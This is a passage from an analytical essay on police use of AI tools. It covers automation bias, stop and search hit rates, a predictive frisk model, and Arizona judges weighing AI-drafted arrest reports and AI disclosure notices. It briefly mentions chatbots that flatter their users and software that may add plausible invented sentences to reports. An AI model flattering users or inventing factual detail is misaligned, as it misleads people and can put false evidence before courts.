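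In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) applies this research to police. Vagle argues that AI tools hide how they reach a result, that officers come to treat the result as established fact, and that the tool then becomes an "accountability sink", which lets a department blame the software for its own errors. The main example is Angela Lipps. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, and apologized for any effect on the community's trust, but did not apologize to Lipps.

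Vagle gives no measurements of how often officers defer to software, and part of the argument is about chatbots that flatter their users, which has little bearing on software that returns a list of faces. The claim that a department cannot correct a tool it cannot look inside is also too strong, since the department can still test the tool. But Vagle's point about blame seems right. Lipps's bank records would have cleared her, but each agency could assume that getting them was someone else's job, just as the San Francisco officers each left the plate check to a colleague.

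However, people do not always defer to an alert. The officials who reviewed air passengers rejected at least five matches in six, and ShotSpotter's critics do not say that its reviewers approve everything. The officials reviewing passenger matches had a duty to decide each case and could look at information that the automated check had not used. A patrol officer who hears that the computer has identified a robber may have no such duty and no additional information.

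Combining people with AI does not reliably produce better decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was more accurate. A legislature that wants human review to reduce errors should therefore ask what the reviewer knows that the system does not.

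### Officers without the machine

Critics of human review have a good argument against simply leaving decisions to officers. Courts often defer to police expertise, though Lvovsky notes in the Yale Law Journal that critics have questioned whether officers have any. Unaided searches often produce poor results. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge reviewed 4.4 million stops by New York police between 2004 and 2012. Officers frisked the person in about half of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks.

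Traffic searches succeed more often than frisks. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, found that state patrol officers discovered contraband in 32% of searches of white drivers, 29% of searches of Black drivers and 24% of searches of Hispanic drivers. For city police, the figures were 18%, 14% and 11%. An alert with a PPV of 20% is about as accurate as many of these searches and more accurate than nearly all the frisks.

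A favourable comparison with frisks and traffic searches does not make the alert good enough. A frisk requires only reasonable suspicion, and drivers consented to many of the traffic searches, which then required no suspicion. A fairer comparison is with searches that require probable cause, such as those under drug warrants, for which Bambauer's range of 38% to 61% is about two to three times 20%. Poor results from frisks are a reason to frisk fewer people rather than to search others on weak alerts.

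Software can still help officers search less and find more. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, studied New York stops in which officers suspected someone of having an illegal weapon. They estimated the chance of finding one from facts the officers had recorded, such as the location, the time and a suspicious bulge. In more than 40% of the stops, that chance was below 1%. Police could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest chance of finding one.

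In that study, the officer supplied the observations and the model weighted them, whereas usually a machine raises suspicion and a person approves it. This may be the better division of labor, since officers can see a bulge and a computer can track how often bulges turn out to be guns. The model learned only from people whom officers chose to stop, so its estimates may not hold for other people on the street. An officer who knew the formula could also report bulges more often to raise the model's estimate.

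### Whose account the judge is weighing

All of these rules assume that a person tells the judge what happened. In November 2026, an Arizona court was unsure whether a person had done so. A state trooper had arrested a driver for drunk driving on October 29. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the arrest report said he was driving at 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol, had open containers in the car and showed "six out of six" signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It ended with a notice that an AI tool called Truleo had helped generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations.

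Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, released a DUI suspect because he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations. He said the things he could not assess included the trooper's observations and even the signature (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). His order did not stop prosecutors from going ahead with the case. The allegations, if true, were plainly enough for probable cause.

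The state police reasonably answer that their policy makes the trooper the author and requires him to check the draft against body-camera footage before a supervisor reviews it. An officer who dictates a report to a clerk is still giving his own account. Nobody can put software under oath, but if the officer swears to the report, a defendant can accuse him under *Franks* of lying.

Fenzel's doubt is still serious. Unlike a clerk typing what the officer said, generative software can add a plausible sentence of its own, and drunk-driving reports are so alike that it would have plenty to draw on. Judges have usually treated specific detail as a sign that someone was there and saw it, but detail is weaker evidence of that if software can supply it. The officer might catch an invented sentence, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that he often would not. The ACLU argues that busy officers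 will not check such drafts properly. It adds that one vendor, Axon, has offered to insert nonsense text to make sure they do, but that departments often leave such safeguards unused.

The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes Fenzel's next case, in which he took a more measured approach. Police in Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute, and the officer drafted the report with Axon's Draft One, which works from body-camera audio. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge on the facts, because the report itself said that she had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two misdemeanors but gave the evidence less weight because he did not know how much of the report the software had written.

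*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that county prosecutors emailed police agencies about how to disclose the use of AI. In their suggested notice, the officer states that he used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" and not to establish facts or determine probable cause. If every officer pastes the same notice into every report, it will have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a careless officer will sign it as readily as a careful one. The original AI draft, with the officer's changes marked, would be much more useful to a judge, who could compare it with the recording and ask the officer about any sentence that neither the recording nor his notes support.
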